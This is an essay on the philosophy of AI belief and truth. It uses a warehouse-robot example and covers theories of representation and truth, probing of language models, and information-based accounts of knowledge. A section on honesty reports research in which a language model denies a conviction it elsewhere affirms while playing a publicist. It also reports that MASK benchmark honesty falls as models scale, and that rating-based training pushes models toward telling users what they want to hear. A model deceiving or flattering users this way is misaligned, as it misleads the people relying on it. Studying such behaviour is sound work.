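# What makes an AI's belief correct: truth, representation and calibration

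## What is asked when an AI's belief is called correct

In artificial intelligence, a belief is a state of a system that stands for things being a certain way and guides what the system does. A route planner holds that a bridge is open and sends a driver across it. A chatbot has some internal state that leads it to name Canberra as the capital of Australia. Judging these beliefs correct by checking the bridge or an atlas assumes answers to three questions: what truth is, what connects a state inside a machine to a thing outside it, and how a claim held at 80 percent confidence can be right or wrong when the bridge is either open or shut. Philosophers have long argued about truth and representation, and statisticians about degrees of belief. Both groups can now test their answers on trained AI systems.

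Saying that a machine has beliefs does not assume that it is conscious. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, credited even a thermostat with three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and offered them as a simple case of a way of talking that helps people predict and repair more complicated machines. When the upstairs rooms in McCarthy's own house were too hot, the upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a valve was stuck, and the hot water kept flowing. So a machine can do the wrong thing even when all its beliefs are true, and a false belief is only one kind of fault. Readers who object to the word "belief" can follow Chalmers (2025),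 in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, and speak of a system's models and probabilities, which explain much the same things without suggesting a mind.

### A robot and a crate

A warehouse robot that fetches crates has a camera on each side. It drives down an aisle with shelf 3 on the left and shelf 4 on the right. When a camera detects the label of a certain crate, a program writes the shelf number into a memory register. When an order comes in, the robot drives to the shelf whose number is in the register. The register now reads "crate on 3". Whether that is correct depends on the answers to four questions: which inner state is the belief, what that state represents about the world, what the fact is, and how to compare the two.

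The robot holds several records of the crate: the last camera image, the register, and a status line on a screen for the staff. Suppose the crate is on shelf 3 and the register reads 3, but the screen lags and still shows shelf 4. Whether the robot's belief counts as true then depends on whether we take the register or the screen to be the belief. The register is the better candidate because it controls the wheels, while the screen has no effect on them.

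Philosophers call the physical or computational state that carries a belief its vehicle. The belief's content is the way the world would have to be for it to be true. A vehicle together with its content is a representation. Martínez explains in *Mental Representation* (2025) that the word "vehicle" is useful because researchers can use it to discuss an inner state before deciding what, if anything, it represents. Egan illustrates the distinction in *How to think about mental content* (2013) with an adding device. The device passes through physical states, each causing the next, and it adds because someone can pair those states with numbers so that the state for *n* followed by the state for *m* always produces the state for *n* + *m*. The states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents. Egan also points out that such pairings are easy to find, which is why many philosophers look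 for a stronger relation to determine what a state is about.

Whether the robot's belief is correct can depend on which content we give it. Suppose the staff renumber the shelves overnight, so that the old shelf 3 becomes shelf 7 and some other shelf takes the number 3. Nobody touches the crate or the register. The belief is now false if its content is "the crate is on the shelf labeled 3", but still true if its content is "the crate is on that shelf", meaning the one the robot passed yesterday. How the robot uses the register gives some guidance about which content the belief has. A robot that steers by the signs on the shelves will go to the wrong place, while one that looks the number up in yesterday's floor plan will reach the crate.

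If the numbering stays the same but a technician swaps two camera cables, the register records a crate on the right-hand shelf, shelf 4, as being on the left-hand shelf, shelf 3. This is a misrepresentation, a state whose content doesn't match the world. Martínez lists allowing for such cases among the conditions that any theory of representation has to meet. The register is bit for bit the same as it would be with working cameras and a crate on shelf 3, so nobody could find the error by studying the register alone.

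Even this verdict depends on an assumption about what the entries mean. Imagine that the steering cables were swapped too, and that the robot has run that way for years. Crates on shelf 4 produce a "3" in the register, and a "3" in the register sends the robot to shelf 4, so it always finds its crate. It seems at least as reasonable to say that "3" means shelf 4 in this machine as to say that all its entries are false. The fact that an entry is checked against also has to be specified, at least by a time. An entry made at noon may be true of noon but false of 12:05, after a worker has moved the crate.

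Finally, the robot may believe to degree 0.8 that the crate is on shelf 3, instead of believing it outright. This degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, is called a credence. A credence of 0.8 doesn't exactly match the fact whether or not the crate is there, but it is closer than 0.6 if the crate is there and further off if it isn't. Comparing a credence with the fact therefore requires a measure of distance, while a yes-or-no belief only has to match.

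### What people have called an AI's belief

The register is the easy case, because an engineer chose the code and can look up what each entry means. The same is true of databases and older AI programs. McCarthy described a design for a program that stores sentences about the world, draws inferences from them and acts on the conclusions. The natural candidates for that program's beliefs are the sentences in its memory. Talking about beliefs also helps with ordinary software. McCarthy noted that when a shared computer refuses to run someone's job, the system may "believe" that the user's quota is exhausted or that the job has just run, and a technician can often test these guesses while knowing little about the system's inner workings.

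In robotics, "belief" is a technical term. Course notes from the University of Chicago define a robot's belief as a probability distribution over all the states it might be in. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2011) gives the example of a robot that does not know where it is in a building. At first, every position is equally probable. When the robot senses a door, the program raises the probability of every place next to a door and lowers the rest, though not to zero, so the belief has several peaks. When the robot rolls forward a meter, the program shifts the whole distribution along and blurs it a little, because wheels slip. The program then multiplies new sensor data into the distribution, and most of the probability gathers at one spot.

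The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still uses the word this way, and describes storing such a belief either as a single bell curve or as a cloud of sample positions called particles. The format limits what the belief can represent. A cloud of particles can represent "I am at the north door or the south door", but a bell curve cannot because it has only one peak.

An image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into kinds, outputs a probability for each label, perhaps 0.92 for "crate", 0.06 for "pallet" and 0.02 for "cart". In the usual design, these numbers have to add up to 1 over a list of labels that the makers drew up. A classifier with only these three labels will therefore divide the full probability among them even when it is shown a dog. This is a reason to doubt that the 0.92 is the system's credence that the object is a crate.

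### How a language model works

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It works on tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a chain of computations called layers. In each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "bat" may shift away from the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. The model's final output is a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana"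 a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). To write a longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

The model gets its abilities from training. In pre-training, a program gives the model the opening of an existing passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to make that token more probable. The program repeats this on text from a large part of the internet. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, and often train it on human ratings as well. People rate several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. A second model that predicts these ratings usually does some of the rating. Many recent models also learn to write out reasoning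 before they answer.

Pre-training rewards a language model for matching what people wrote, and human ratings reward it for saying what people like, so neither rewards truth directly. Herrmann and Levinstein say that models become better at "telling users what they want to hear". Some critics conclude that a language model cannot have beliefs, since it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Experiments are needed to find out whether any model does this.

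At least three things could count as a language model's belief. The first is the probability it gives a token. If the prompt is "The crate is on shelf" and the model gives "3" a probability of 0.6, it might be said to have a credence of 0.6 that the crate is on shelf 3. But this is a probability about the next piece of text, and some of the remaining 0.4 may go to "three" or "number", which need not reflect any doubt about the crate. Training on ratings also shifts these probabilities toward answers that people preferred. The second candidate is the model's activations, where Chalmers locates its active judgments. He locates its standing beliefs, which it could call on but is not now using, in the weights. The third is the model's statements, which are the easiest to collect. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use more than single statements. They infer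 one hidden number from a model's outputs, treat it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it predicts them well enough that Smolin and Wilder find it useful to describe the models as holding beliefs.

Activations carry no labels, so researchers read them with a probe, a small separate classifier. Suppose the warehouse robot ran on a neural network with no register marked "shelf". An engineer could place the crate on each shelf many times, record the network's activations each time, and train the probe to predict the shelf number from the activations alone. If the probe then does well on recordings it wasn't trained on, the network contains information about the shelf. Chalmers describes a real case in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then successfully trained probes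 to tell from its activations what was on each square, such as whether there was a black tile on e4.

A working probe does not prove that the network uses what the probe finds, because activations may correlate with things that play no part in the output. So researchers also change the activations and check whether the output changes. In the Othello network, they changed the pattern for a black tile on e4 into the pattern for a white one, and the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. This is much better evidence that the network uses the pattern, and it is the same kind of reason we have for preferring the robot's register to its screen.

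Research on probing has also used some terms loosely. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on AI research by a philosopher of mind, points out that researchers use "feature" both for something in the network, such as a direction among its activations, and for something in the picture, such as a dog's snout. Researchers can ask about a representation's content, such as whether the network represents dogs or merely fluffy things, or about its vehicle, such as which layer does the representing. Answering one question may not answer the other.

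### True, justified, useful and honest

A belief is justified when the system has good grounds for it, but a justified belief can still be false. In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has stored a probability of 98 percent that it is daytime under a clear sky. Someone ships the computer to another continent, where its sensors detect a night sky. The AI had reasoned well from the evidence it had, but it was wrong. A belief can also be true by luck, without being justified. The robot with the swapped camera cables records that a crate is on shelf 3 when it is on shelf 4, and the entry becomes true only because a worker then happens to move the crate to shelf 3.

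A false belief can also be useful. Suppose the robot's battery gauge reads ten points too low. The robot then heads for its charger early and never runs out of power in an aisle, as it sometimes did when the gauge was accurate, so the warehouse runs better. True beliefs do tend to serve a system well. Yudkowsky compares them to a city map, which is more likely to get a traveler to the airport if it is accurate. But whether a particular belief helps depends on the rest of the machine. If an engineer corrects the battery level at which the robot turns back, the same false reading only causes unnecessary trips to the charger.

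A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, even if that belief is false because it doesn't match the world. If the robot has a loudspeaker that announces whatever is in the register, its announcements are honest even when the cameras are miswired. Language models can do the opposite, making a dishonest statement despite having a correct belief. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) shows a model answering "Yes" to a plain question about whether a member of a well-known family was convicted of a crime in 2021. When playing the family's publicist, the model assured a member of the public that there had never been a conviction on record.

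*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the accuracy of a model's beliefs separately from its honesty. The researchers treat a model's answer as its belief if nothing pushes the model to deceive, the answer stays the same when the question is asked three times and, for yes-or-no claims, it agrees with the model's answers to two related questions. They then put the model under pressure to see whether it contradicts that belief. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

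That result dates from early 2025. Honesty scores on the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, now range from about 42 to 96 out of 100. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model didn't lie, so evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief to contradict also count toward it.

The method assumes that the answer a model gives without pressure is what it believes. Hopkins and colleagues raise the possibility that a model holds different beliefs while playing a publicist. If so, its denial would be false but not a lie, and the researchers would be wrong to call it one, because they compared it with the wrong belief.

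## Truth as correspondence to the facts, and its rivals

When the robot's register reads "crate on 3" and the crate is on shelf 3, most people would say that the entry is true because it fits the facts. This is the correspondence theory of truth, which in its broadest form holds that a belief is true because of some relation between the belief and the world. Versions differ over what the relation is and which part of the world it involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* reports a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments. In it, 50.8 percent accepted or leaned toward correspondence, 24.8 percent toward deflationism (the view that truth has no underlying nature to discover), and 6.9 percent toward theories that define truth by what people can know or justify.

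### From Aristotle to Russell

According to Aristotle, we speak truly when we say that something is so and it is, or that it isn't so and it isn't. This formula doesn't mention facts or correspondence, so some deflationists claim him as a forerunner too.

For most of its history, the correspondence theory was about objects. A judgment refers to an object with its subject and describes it with its predicate, and the judgment is true if and only if the predicate fits the object. Plato reached this analysis in answering some of the Sophists, who argued that nobody can judge falsely, because to judge falsely is to judge what is not, and what is not isn't there to be judged. Plato replied that "Theaetetus sits" has two parts, a name and a verb. If the sentence is false, Theaetetus and sitting both still exist, but Theaetetus is in some other state. Similarly, when the robot's entry is false, the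 crate and shelf 3 both exist, but the crate is somewhere else. This version of the theory doesn't cover the many beliefs that don't consist of one subject and one predicate, such as "If the crate isn't on shelf 3, it's on shelf 4."

The version based on facts has no such limit. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1912 that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact", and false when there is none. So if the crate is on shelf 4, the entry "crate on 3" is false because no fact corresponds to it. Other philosophers say that a false entry corresponds to a state of affairs, a way things could be, that doesn't obtain. That state of affairs can be the entry's content whether the entry is true or false. A fact can't, because a false entry has no corresponding fact and so would have no content. But this view requires reality to include the crate's being on shelf 3, even though the crate was never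 there.

Russell and G. E. Moore had earlier held that what we believe is a proposition made up of the things the belief is about, so that a true proposition is itself a fact. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they turned to the correspondence theory around 1910, after they came to doubt that there could be false propositions.

Negative beliefs are a problem for the correspondence theory. Rasmussen (2018), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, gives the example that there are no hobbits, which is true although it's unclear what real thing it could correspond to. The belief "no crate on shelf 5" raises the same difficulty. Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein tried letting only the simplest sentences correspond to facts and using logic to explain the truth of the others, so that "not *p*" is true if and only if "*p*" is false. But then nothing in the world seems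 to make "no crate on shelf 5" true, and Russell ended up accepting negative facts. David Armstrong instead proposed adding a single fact, that the positive facts are all the facts there are. Programmers do something similar when they declare a stock list complete, so that a missing entry for shelf 5 means the shelf is empty.

### Tarski's definition on a small database

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for a whole language without mentioning facts. Suppose the robot's database has two names, K1 and K2, and one predicate, ON3, along with the words "not" and "and". Five rules are enough:

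1. K1 refers to the crate of bolts, and K2 refers to the crate of lamps.
2. A thing satisfies ON3 if and only if it is on shelf 3.
3. A sentence made of ON3 and a name is true if and only if the thing the name refers to satisfies ON3.
4. "Not S" is true if and only if S is not true.
5. "S and T" is true if and only if S is true and T is true.

Suppose the bolts are on shelf 3 and the lamps are on shelf 4. K1 refers to the bolts, which satisfy ON3, so "ON3 K1" is true. K2 refers to the lamps, which don't satisfy ON3, so "ON3 K2" is not true, and by rule 4 "not ON3 K2" is true. By rule 5, "ON3 K1 and not ON3 K2" is also true. The rules determine whether each sentence of the language is true, however long it is, and they make "not ON3 K2" true without a negative fact for it to correspond to.

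Glanzberg (2014), in *Representation and the Modern Correspondence Theory of Truth*, argues that this method serves the purpose of the older theory better. Objects and their properties replace facts, and the rules for combining words replace the supposed match between the structures of sentences and facts. But rules 1 and 2 only list what the words stand for. Hartry Field complained in 1972 that such a list explains nothing. He compared it to a list of the valences of the chemical elements, which may be correct but, unlike quantum theory, doesn't explain why the elements have those valences.

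In the toy database, changing the list can change which entries are true. If rule 1 is changed so that K1 refers to the lamps and K2 to the bolts, all the rules work as before, but "ON3 K1" becomes false, although nobody has touched the crates or the database. Tarski's definition doesn't determine which version of rule 1 is right for this robot. Field hoped that a theory of causes would. On such a theory, K1 might refer to the bolts because the label on that crate causes the entries containing K1. As Glanzberg says, no such theory has won general acceptance.

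The rules also assume that beliefs have parts like names and predicates. Glanzberg limits the theory to systems whose basic parts refer to things and combine into something like sentences. A database is such a system, but a neural network's activations may not be. Philips, in *Mirroring without Metaphysics* (2002), defines correspondence more loosely as accurate representation, the relation between a good map and the terrain or a good blueprint and the building. Philips argues that we can recognize this relation without any deep theory of how maps or sentences represent. That is easier to accept for maps, which often come with a legend, than for a trained network, which has none.

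### Deflationism

"It is true that the crate is on shelf 3" seems to mean no more than "The crate is on shelf 3." Frank Ramsey made this point in the 1920s with the example "It is true that Caesar was murdered." Deflationists conclude that sentences of the form "'*p*' is true if and only if *p*" cover everything there is to say about truth. Tarski required any definition of truth to yield sentences of this form, but thought there could be more to say.

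The best argument for deflationism is that true beliefs seem to have nothing in common beyond being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) compares the statements that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun. Political history explains why the first is true, and the physics of the solar system explains why the second is. Mammals, by contrast, share a line of descent that explains why they are all mammals.

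Deflationists still think the word "true" is useful, because it lets us generalize. Someone may trust the robot's log without having read it. To endorse it without using "true", that person would have to say that if the log lists the crate on shelf 3 then the crate is on shelf 3, that if it lists the pallet on shelf 6 then the pallet is on shelf 6, and so on through every possible entry. With the word, they can just say "Everything in the log is true."

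Deflationists and correspondence theorists agree that the robot is wrong if its register reads "crate on 3" and the crate isn't on shelf 3. They disagree about whether truth explains anything. It seems to explain success, since robots with true entries fetch the right crates. In a single case, we can avoid the word "true" by saying that the robot succeeded because its register read "crate on 3" and the crate was on shelf 3. Deflationists treat the general claim as shorthand for a long list of such cases. Critics reply that it looks more like a law. We take the fact that metal objects conduct electricity to show that being metal helps explain why something conducts, and critics see no reason to treat being true differently.

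Philip Kitcher adds that listing successes separately misses a pattern, as when a traveler repeatedly finds the way using the same accurate map.

Kitcher's point has some force for a robot whose register is right day after day because the same cameras update it. A deflationist can answer that the cameras explain this success, since they produce a 3 when the crate is on shelf 3, a 4 when it is on shelf 4, and so on. On this view, the word "true" only abbreviates the full list of such cases.

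### Coherence

On the coherence theory, a belief is true if it fits into a system of beliefs. The best argument for it comes from how people check things. A technician who doubts the register compares it with the camera log, the stock list and the sight of the shelf, and each of these provides another record or belief. If fit among beliefs is all that anyone can check, it seems pointless to define truth as anything else. On this view, the robot is wrong when its entry conflicts with the rest of the system, for example when a scale under shelf 3 reads zero.

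Suppose, though, that a thief takes the crate at night and every record still places it on shelf 3. The records cohere, but the shelf is empty. Or suppose that two robots keep separate, internally consistent databases, one placing the crate on shelf 3 and the other on shelf 4. The coherence theorist then seems forced either to accept a contradiction or to say that "the crate is on shelf 3" is true for one robot and false for the other. Committed coherentists deny that such cases are possible, but it's hard to see what could rule them out unless our beliefs largely determine the facts, which few people would accept about a crate. Coherence works better as evidence of truth. If two entries put the crate on different shelves at the same moment, at least one is false.

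### Usefulness and prediction

Pragmatists tie truth to what a belief does for whoever holds it. In Richard Rorty's version, as Philips summarizes it, truth is "what's good for us to believe". Rorty argues that we can't compare our beliefs with the world itself. We have only practices for justifying them, and we can judge those practices by whether they give us beliefs that are good to have. The robot would then be wrong if acting on its entry turned out badly. But then the battery gauge that reads ten points too low would go from correct to incorrect when an engineer adjusted the level at which the robot turns back, even if the reading and the charge stayed the same.

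A predictive account avoids this result by holding that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts experience. The gauge is then wrong because the battery lasts longer than the gauge predicts. The argument for this account is that experience is the one thing nobody can avoid relying on, since even doubts about the senses rest on evidence from the senses.

For a robot, experience would have to mean sensor readings. The robot with swapped camera cables records a crate on shelf 4 as being on shelf 3. Whenever it drives down the aisle, it uses that entry to predict a signal on the left-hand input, and the signal arrives. The entry is true if only the camera readings count. It fails only when the robot reaches for shelf 3 and grips nothing. A defender of the experience-based view could count every reading the robot would get if it looked everywhere, but it's hard to specify those readings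 without first saying where the crate is.

### Can anyone compare a belief with the world?

The most influential objection to correspondence runs as follows:

1. If truth is correspondence, then knowing that a belief is true requires knowing that it corresponds to reality.
2. Knowing that requires comparing the belief with reality itself.
3. Nobody can make this comparison, because whatever we perceive or record is one more representation.
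4. So if truth is correspondence, nobody can know that any belief about the world is true.

Since we do know such things, the objector concludes, truth must be something else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to the first two premises. People knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew that water is H2O, so we can know that something has a property without knowing what the property consists in. Likewise, we may be able to know that a belief is true without knowing that truth consists in correspondence. Against the second premise, someone who sees the crate on the shelf can come to know that it's there without comparing a belief with anything. The objection also threatens the coherence theory, since checking a belief against all one's other beliefs is no easier.

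Some writers on rationality answer the third premise by comparing beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. A belief determines what its holder expects, but what happens depends on the world. When the robot scans shelf 3 again, its program compares only a new record with an old one. But light from the shelf produced the new record, regardless of what the register held before, so the shelf affects the result. The new record may still be wrong, and a fault in the cameras could go undetected however many times the robot scans. This shows only that knowledge of the world is fallible, and the objection needs a much stronger conclusion.

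### Are facts anything more than true sentences?

We can point to a crate and a shelf, but we can pick out the fact that the crate is on the shelf only by using the sentence "the crate is on the shelf". W. V. Quine concluded that facts are "projected from true sentences for the sake of correspondence". If so, we only repeat a sentence when we try to explain its truth by citing a fact.

Defenders of facts reply that a list of objects leaves something out. Crate A being on top of crate B is a different fact from crate B being on top of crate A, even though both involve the same crates and the same relation. We can also see that a crate is on a shelf, which is different from seeing the crate and seeing the shelf.

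Donald Davidson argued in 1969 that if true sentences correspond to facts at all, they all correspond to the same one. "The crate is on shelf 3" is logically equivalent to "The number *x* such that *x* = 7 and the crate is on shelf 3 is the number 7." The description in that sentence picks out 7, and so does "the number *x* such that *x* = 7 and Canberra is the capital of Australia". Replacing the first description with the second gives a sentence logically equivalent to "Canberra is the capital of Australia". If none of these steps changes the fact, the robot's entry corresponds to the fact that Canberra is the capital, and to every other fact. Critics reject both assumptions behind the steps. They argue that logically equivalent sentences may state different facts, and that swapping descriptions may change the fact even when swapping names would not.

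A correspondence theorist can also give up facts and keep Tarski's rules, as Glanzberg does. Neither Quine's complaint nor Davidson's argument touches that version.

### Is the territory a needless assumption?

Other writers on rationality think the map metaphor itself causes confusion. They argue that to judge a map by a territory, we must assume there is a territory before we have any standard of truth, so we can't test the assumption by that standard. Every extra assumption is another chance to be mistaken, and the predictive account needs one fewer. These critics would infer the external world from experience instead of building it into the definition of truth. They keep a version of the metaphor in which predictions are the map and experience is the territory. They also warn that the usual version makes a mind look separate from the world, when it is part of it.

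The correspondence theory assumes less than this argument suggests. Kirkham (1998), in *The common essence of correspondence theories*, points out that someone can hold both that truth is correspondence with facts and that the facts depend on minds, as the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart did. The predictive account also still relies on a kind of matching. A prediction that the left camera will detect a label is right if the camera does detect one, so the prediction has to match sensor readings instead of crates.

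Some claims also seem to be true or false without predicting anything. Light that has traveled far enough from Earth can never return, because the universe is expanding too fast. Nobody could observe whether the light then keeps going or vanishes, yet it seems true that it keeps going.

Defenders of the map metaphor grant that the word "true" is unnecessary in any single case. The AI that was shipped to another continent can note that it believed it was day when it was night. It needs a general idea of truth only to work out which ways of forming beliefs tend to produce accurate ones. Since deflationists also hold that the word "true" exists for generalizing, this defense supports deflationism about as well as it supports the correspondence theory.

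### Why this state has this content

All of these theories start from a state that already has a content. Tarski's rules need a list of what the names refer to. The deflationist's pattern applies to "ON3 K1" only if we know what to put for *p*. Snow's being white makes the sentence "snow is white" true only if the sentence means that snow is white, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on deflationism. Two records clash only if they are about the same crate at the same time. An entry predicts a signal from the left camera only if it is about the shelf on the left.

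None of the theories can therefore settle whether the entries are all false or all true in the robot whose camera and steering cables are both swapped. That depends on whether "3" means shelf 3 or shelf 4 in that machine, and deciding which it means requires a theory of what gives an inner state its content.

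## Whether resemblance or shared information ties a model to the world

The most obvious ways for an inner state to be about something are to resemble it or to carry information about it. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, opened a series of posts that tested both ideas and two refinements of them. Flint asked what physical facts would make it true that knowledge is building up in one corner of a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. He wanted an answer that didn't take agents or computers for granted, so that it would apply to AI systems whose inner workings nobody designed by hand. If a robot vacuum cleaner had built up a detailed model of human psychology, its owner would want to find out by examining the machine, since a machine with such a model might not answer questions honestly.

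### Resemblance

On the first proposal, a region gains knowledge when it comes to look more like its surroundings. This fits a sailor drawing a chart that matches the coast more and more closely. It fails for a chart in a computer's memory, which stores the coastline as a pattern of electric charge shaped nothing like the coast. The robot's register has the same problem, because the number 3 in binary is 011, and three memory cells in that state look no more like shelf 3 than like shelf 4.

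Resemblance isn't enough to make one thing represent another either. Two crates from the same factory resemble each other far more than any record resembles a crate, but neither crate is a record of the other.

Both the digital chart and the paper one would have been different if the coast had been different. Mutual information measures this kind of dependence.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much finding out about one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For a quantity X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the uncertainty, or entropy, is

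H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. If X and Y are independent, the pair is exactly as uncertain as its two parts added up, and the mutual information is zero. Because the measure needs probabilities, nobody can read it off a single arrangement of the world. To apply it to the container, someone would have to set the container up many times with things in different places, and record how the corner and the rest vary together.

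Suppose a technician has wired the sensor on shelf 3 backwards, so that it reports "empty" exactly when the crate is there and "occupied" exactly when it isn't. Let X be whether the crate is there and Y the report, and let the odds be even. Then H(X) and H(Y) are 1 bit each. Only two combinations occur, a crate with "empty" and no crate with "occupied", each with probability one half, so H(X, Y) is also 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, so although every report is false, the sensor carries as much information as any sensor can about a yes-or-no question with even odds.

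Other error rates show the same mismatch, assuming that errors are as common on full shelves as on empty ones:

| Reports that are true | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

How often a sensor is right doesn't determine how much information it carries. One that reports "occupied" or "empty" at random is right half the time and carries no information, while one that always reports the opposite of the truth carries as much as a perfect sensor. A sensor stuck on "occupied" above a shelf that always holds a crate is always right, but it carries zero bits because there is no uncertainty to reduce.

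A program that allows for the wiring can use the backwards sensor perfectly well. Mutual information measures how much someone could learn from a signal if they knew the code, but it doesn't determine the code. It is 1 bit whether "empty" means that the shelf is empty, which makes all the reports false, or that the crate is there, which makes them all true.

Flint also objects that almost everything has mutual information. Light reflected from the Earth strikes a rock in orbit and disturbs its electrons, so the rock acquires an enormous amount of information about human affairs, but it doesn't seem to know anything about them. Similarly, when a computer uses a camera to find an object in the container, light from the object also leaves traces on the computer's metal case.

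A commenter on Flint's post, duck_master, accepted that the rock has this knowledge. Someone who examined it in quantum detail for long enough could work out what people on Earth had been doing. If we consider only the rock's chemistry and larger cracks, it no longer contains that knowledge, so what knowledge an object contains depends on the level at which we describe it. When another commenter asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view, duck_master answered that anything with no relationship to a fact lacks knowledge of it.

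Flint replied that a useful definition should pick out information that is ready for action. A vacuum cleaner that had recorded videos of people would be less worrying than one with a model of their psychology, even if the videos contained all the data needed to build the model. duck_master then proposed that information is ready for action when its representation is simple enough. But notches in a piece of wood that record the moon's path over many nights are very simple, yet they are much less useful for acting on the world than a physics textbook in a complicated file format.

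Other readers doubted that the rock holds so much information. In a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key, the result carries no information about the message for anyone who lacks the key. The traces on the rock likewise depend on everything else that has struck it, and may be little better than noise to anyone who doesn't know the rest. Others would keep mutual information as the most basic form of knowledge and build on it, for example by asking whether the information helps a thing reach some goal.

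These replies may answer the rock example, but the backwards sensor is harder to answer. Its signal is simple, noise hardly affects it, and a program could act on it at once. But we still lack a reason to read "empty" one way instead of the other.

### Information in a digital layer

The next proposal, in Flint's *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, counts only information that a system holds in digital form. A digital abstraction layer is a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer's memory cell, many arrangements of electrons count as "high" and many others as "low". A programmer can predict what the machine will do next from the highs and lows without knowing where any electron is. The robot's register belongs to such a layer but the traces of light on a rock don't, so this proposal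 excludes the rock.

The counterexample is a computer that only records what its camera captures. Suppose one robot keeps ten hours of video of a warehouse, and another uses the same video to compute an accurate list of crates and shelves, then deletes the video. Computation can't add information about the world X beyond what the data Y already contained, so I(X; g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function g. By this measure, the second robot gained no knowledge by making the list and almost certainly lost some by deleting the video. Flint finds this strange, since turning observations into a model that can guide action ought to count as a gain.

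The proposal was also meant to explain how a machine can learn about itself, for example by examining its own processor with an electron microscope. A reader pointed out that a machine's detailed state determines which group it is in, so the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the groups, whether or not the machine has ever examined itself. Flint accepted the point. The digital layer doesn't help with the backwards sensor either, because the sensor's reports are already digital.

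### Effect on action

The last proposal, in Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, is based on what a system does. On this account, gaining knowledge means becoming committed to the world being a certain way. Imagine a computer that has to find a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first, it has a fair chance of succeeding wherever the satellite is. As observations narrow its estimate, it becomes almost certain to succeed if the satellite is where the estimate puts it, and almost certain to fail otherwise.

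This suggests a test. Suppose a go-kart's computer uses a camera to plan each turn. Just as the kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world and replace the turn with a left one. The kart will now do worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, and the size of the loss measures its knowledge of the track. A cruder kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall does no worse after the switch. That is still true if we add a hard drive that records everything, so the kart with the recorder no longer counts as having more knowledge than the kart that plans.

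Unlike mutual information, this account allows for error. After the switch, the first kart steers in a way that would suit a right turn, so its inner state would be correct only if the track turned right. The account also implies that when both sets of the robot's cables are swapped, its "3" means shelf 4, because the crate has to be there for the robot to succeed.

Suppose a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by this definition the ship never accumulated any knowledge. That seems wrong, because anyone who had gone aboard could have seen an accurate map taking shape. The definition's failure to count unused knowledge would also matter for the vacuum cleaner, which might have a model of human psychology that it hasn't yet acted on.

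One reader argued that we call the map knowledge because we expect people to read maps, so a definition has to account for possible readers. Another pointed out that if the map counts because somebody could have used it, the kart's hard drive should count too, since somebody could retrieve it. The difference may be how much computation it takes to get from the record to a decision. A navigator can steer by a map immediately, but would first have to extract the shape of the track from the sensor data. Flint ends without a definition, but the examples suggest that the possible uses of a state matter as well as the actual ones.

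### Matching structure

A subway map looks little like a tunnel system, but it gets the order of the stations right. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence: a pairing of inner states with outer things that preserves relations. Let R be a relation among the inner states and S a relation among the outer things, and let f assign an outer thing to each inner state. Then f preserves the relation if, for all inner states a and b,

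R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

Suppose the robot stores the numbers 1 to 6 for six shelves in a row. Let R be the relation "is one less than" between numbers, and let S be the relation "comes just before, counting from the door" between shelves. If f pairs each number with the right shelf, the robot can find the next shelf by adding one. Structural correspondence seems to require more than a single sensor does, because a whole system of states has to match at once.

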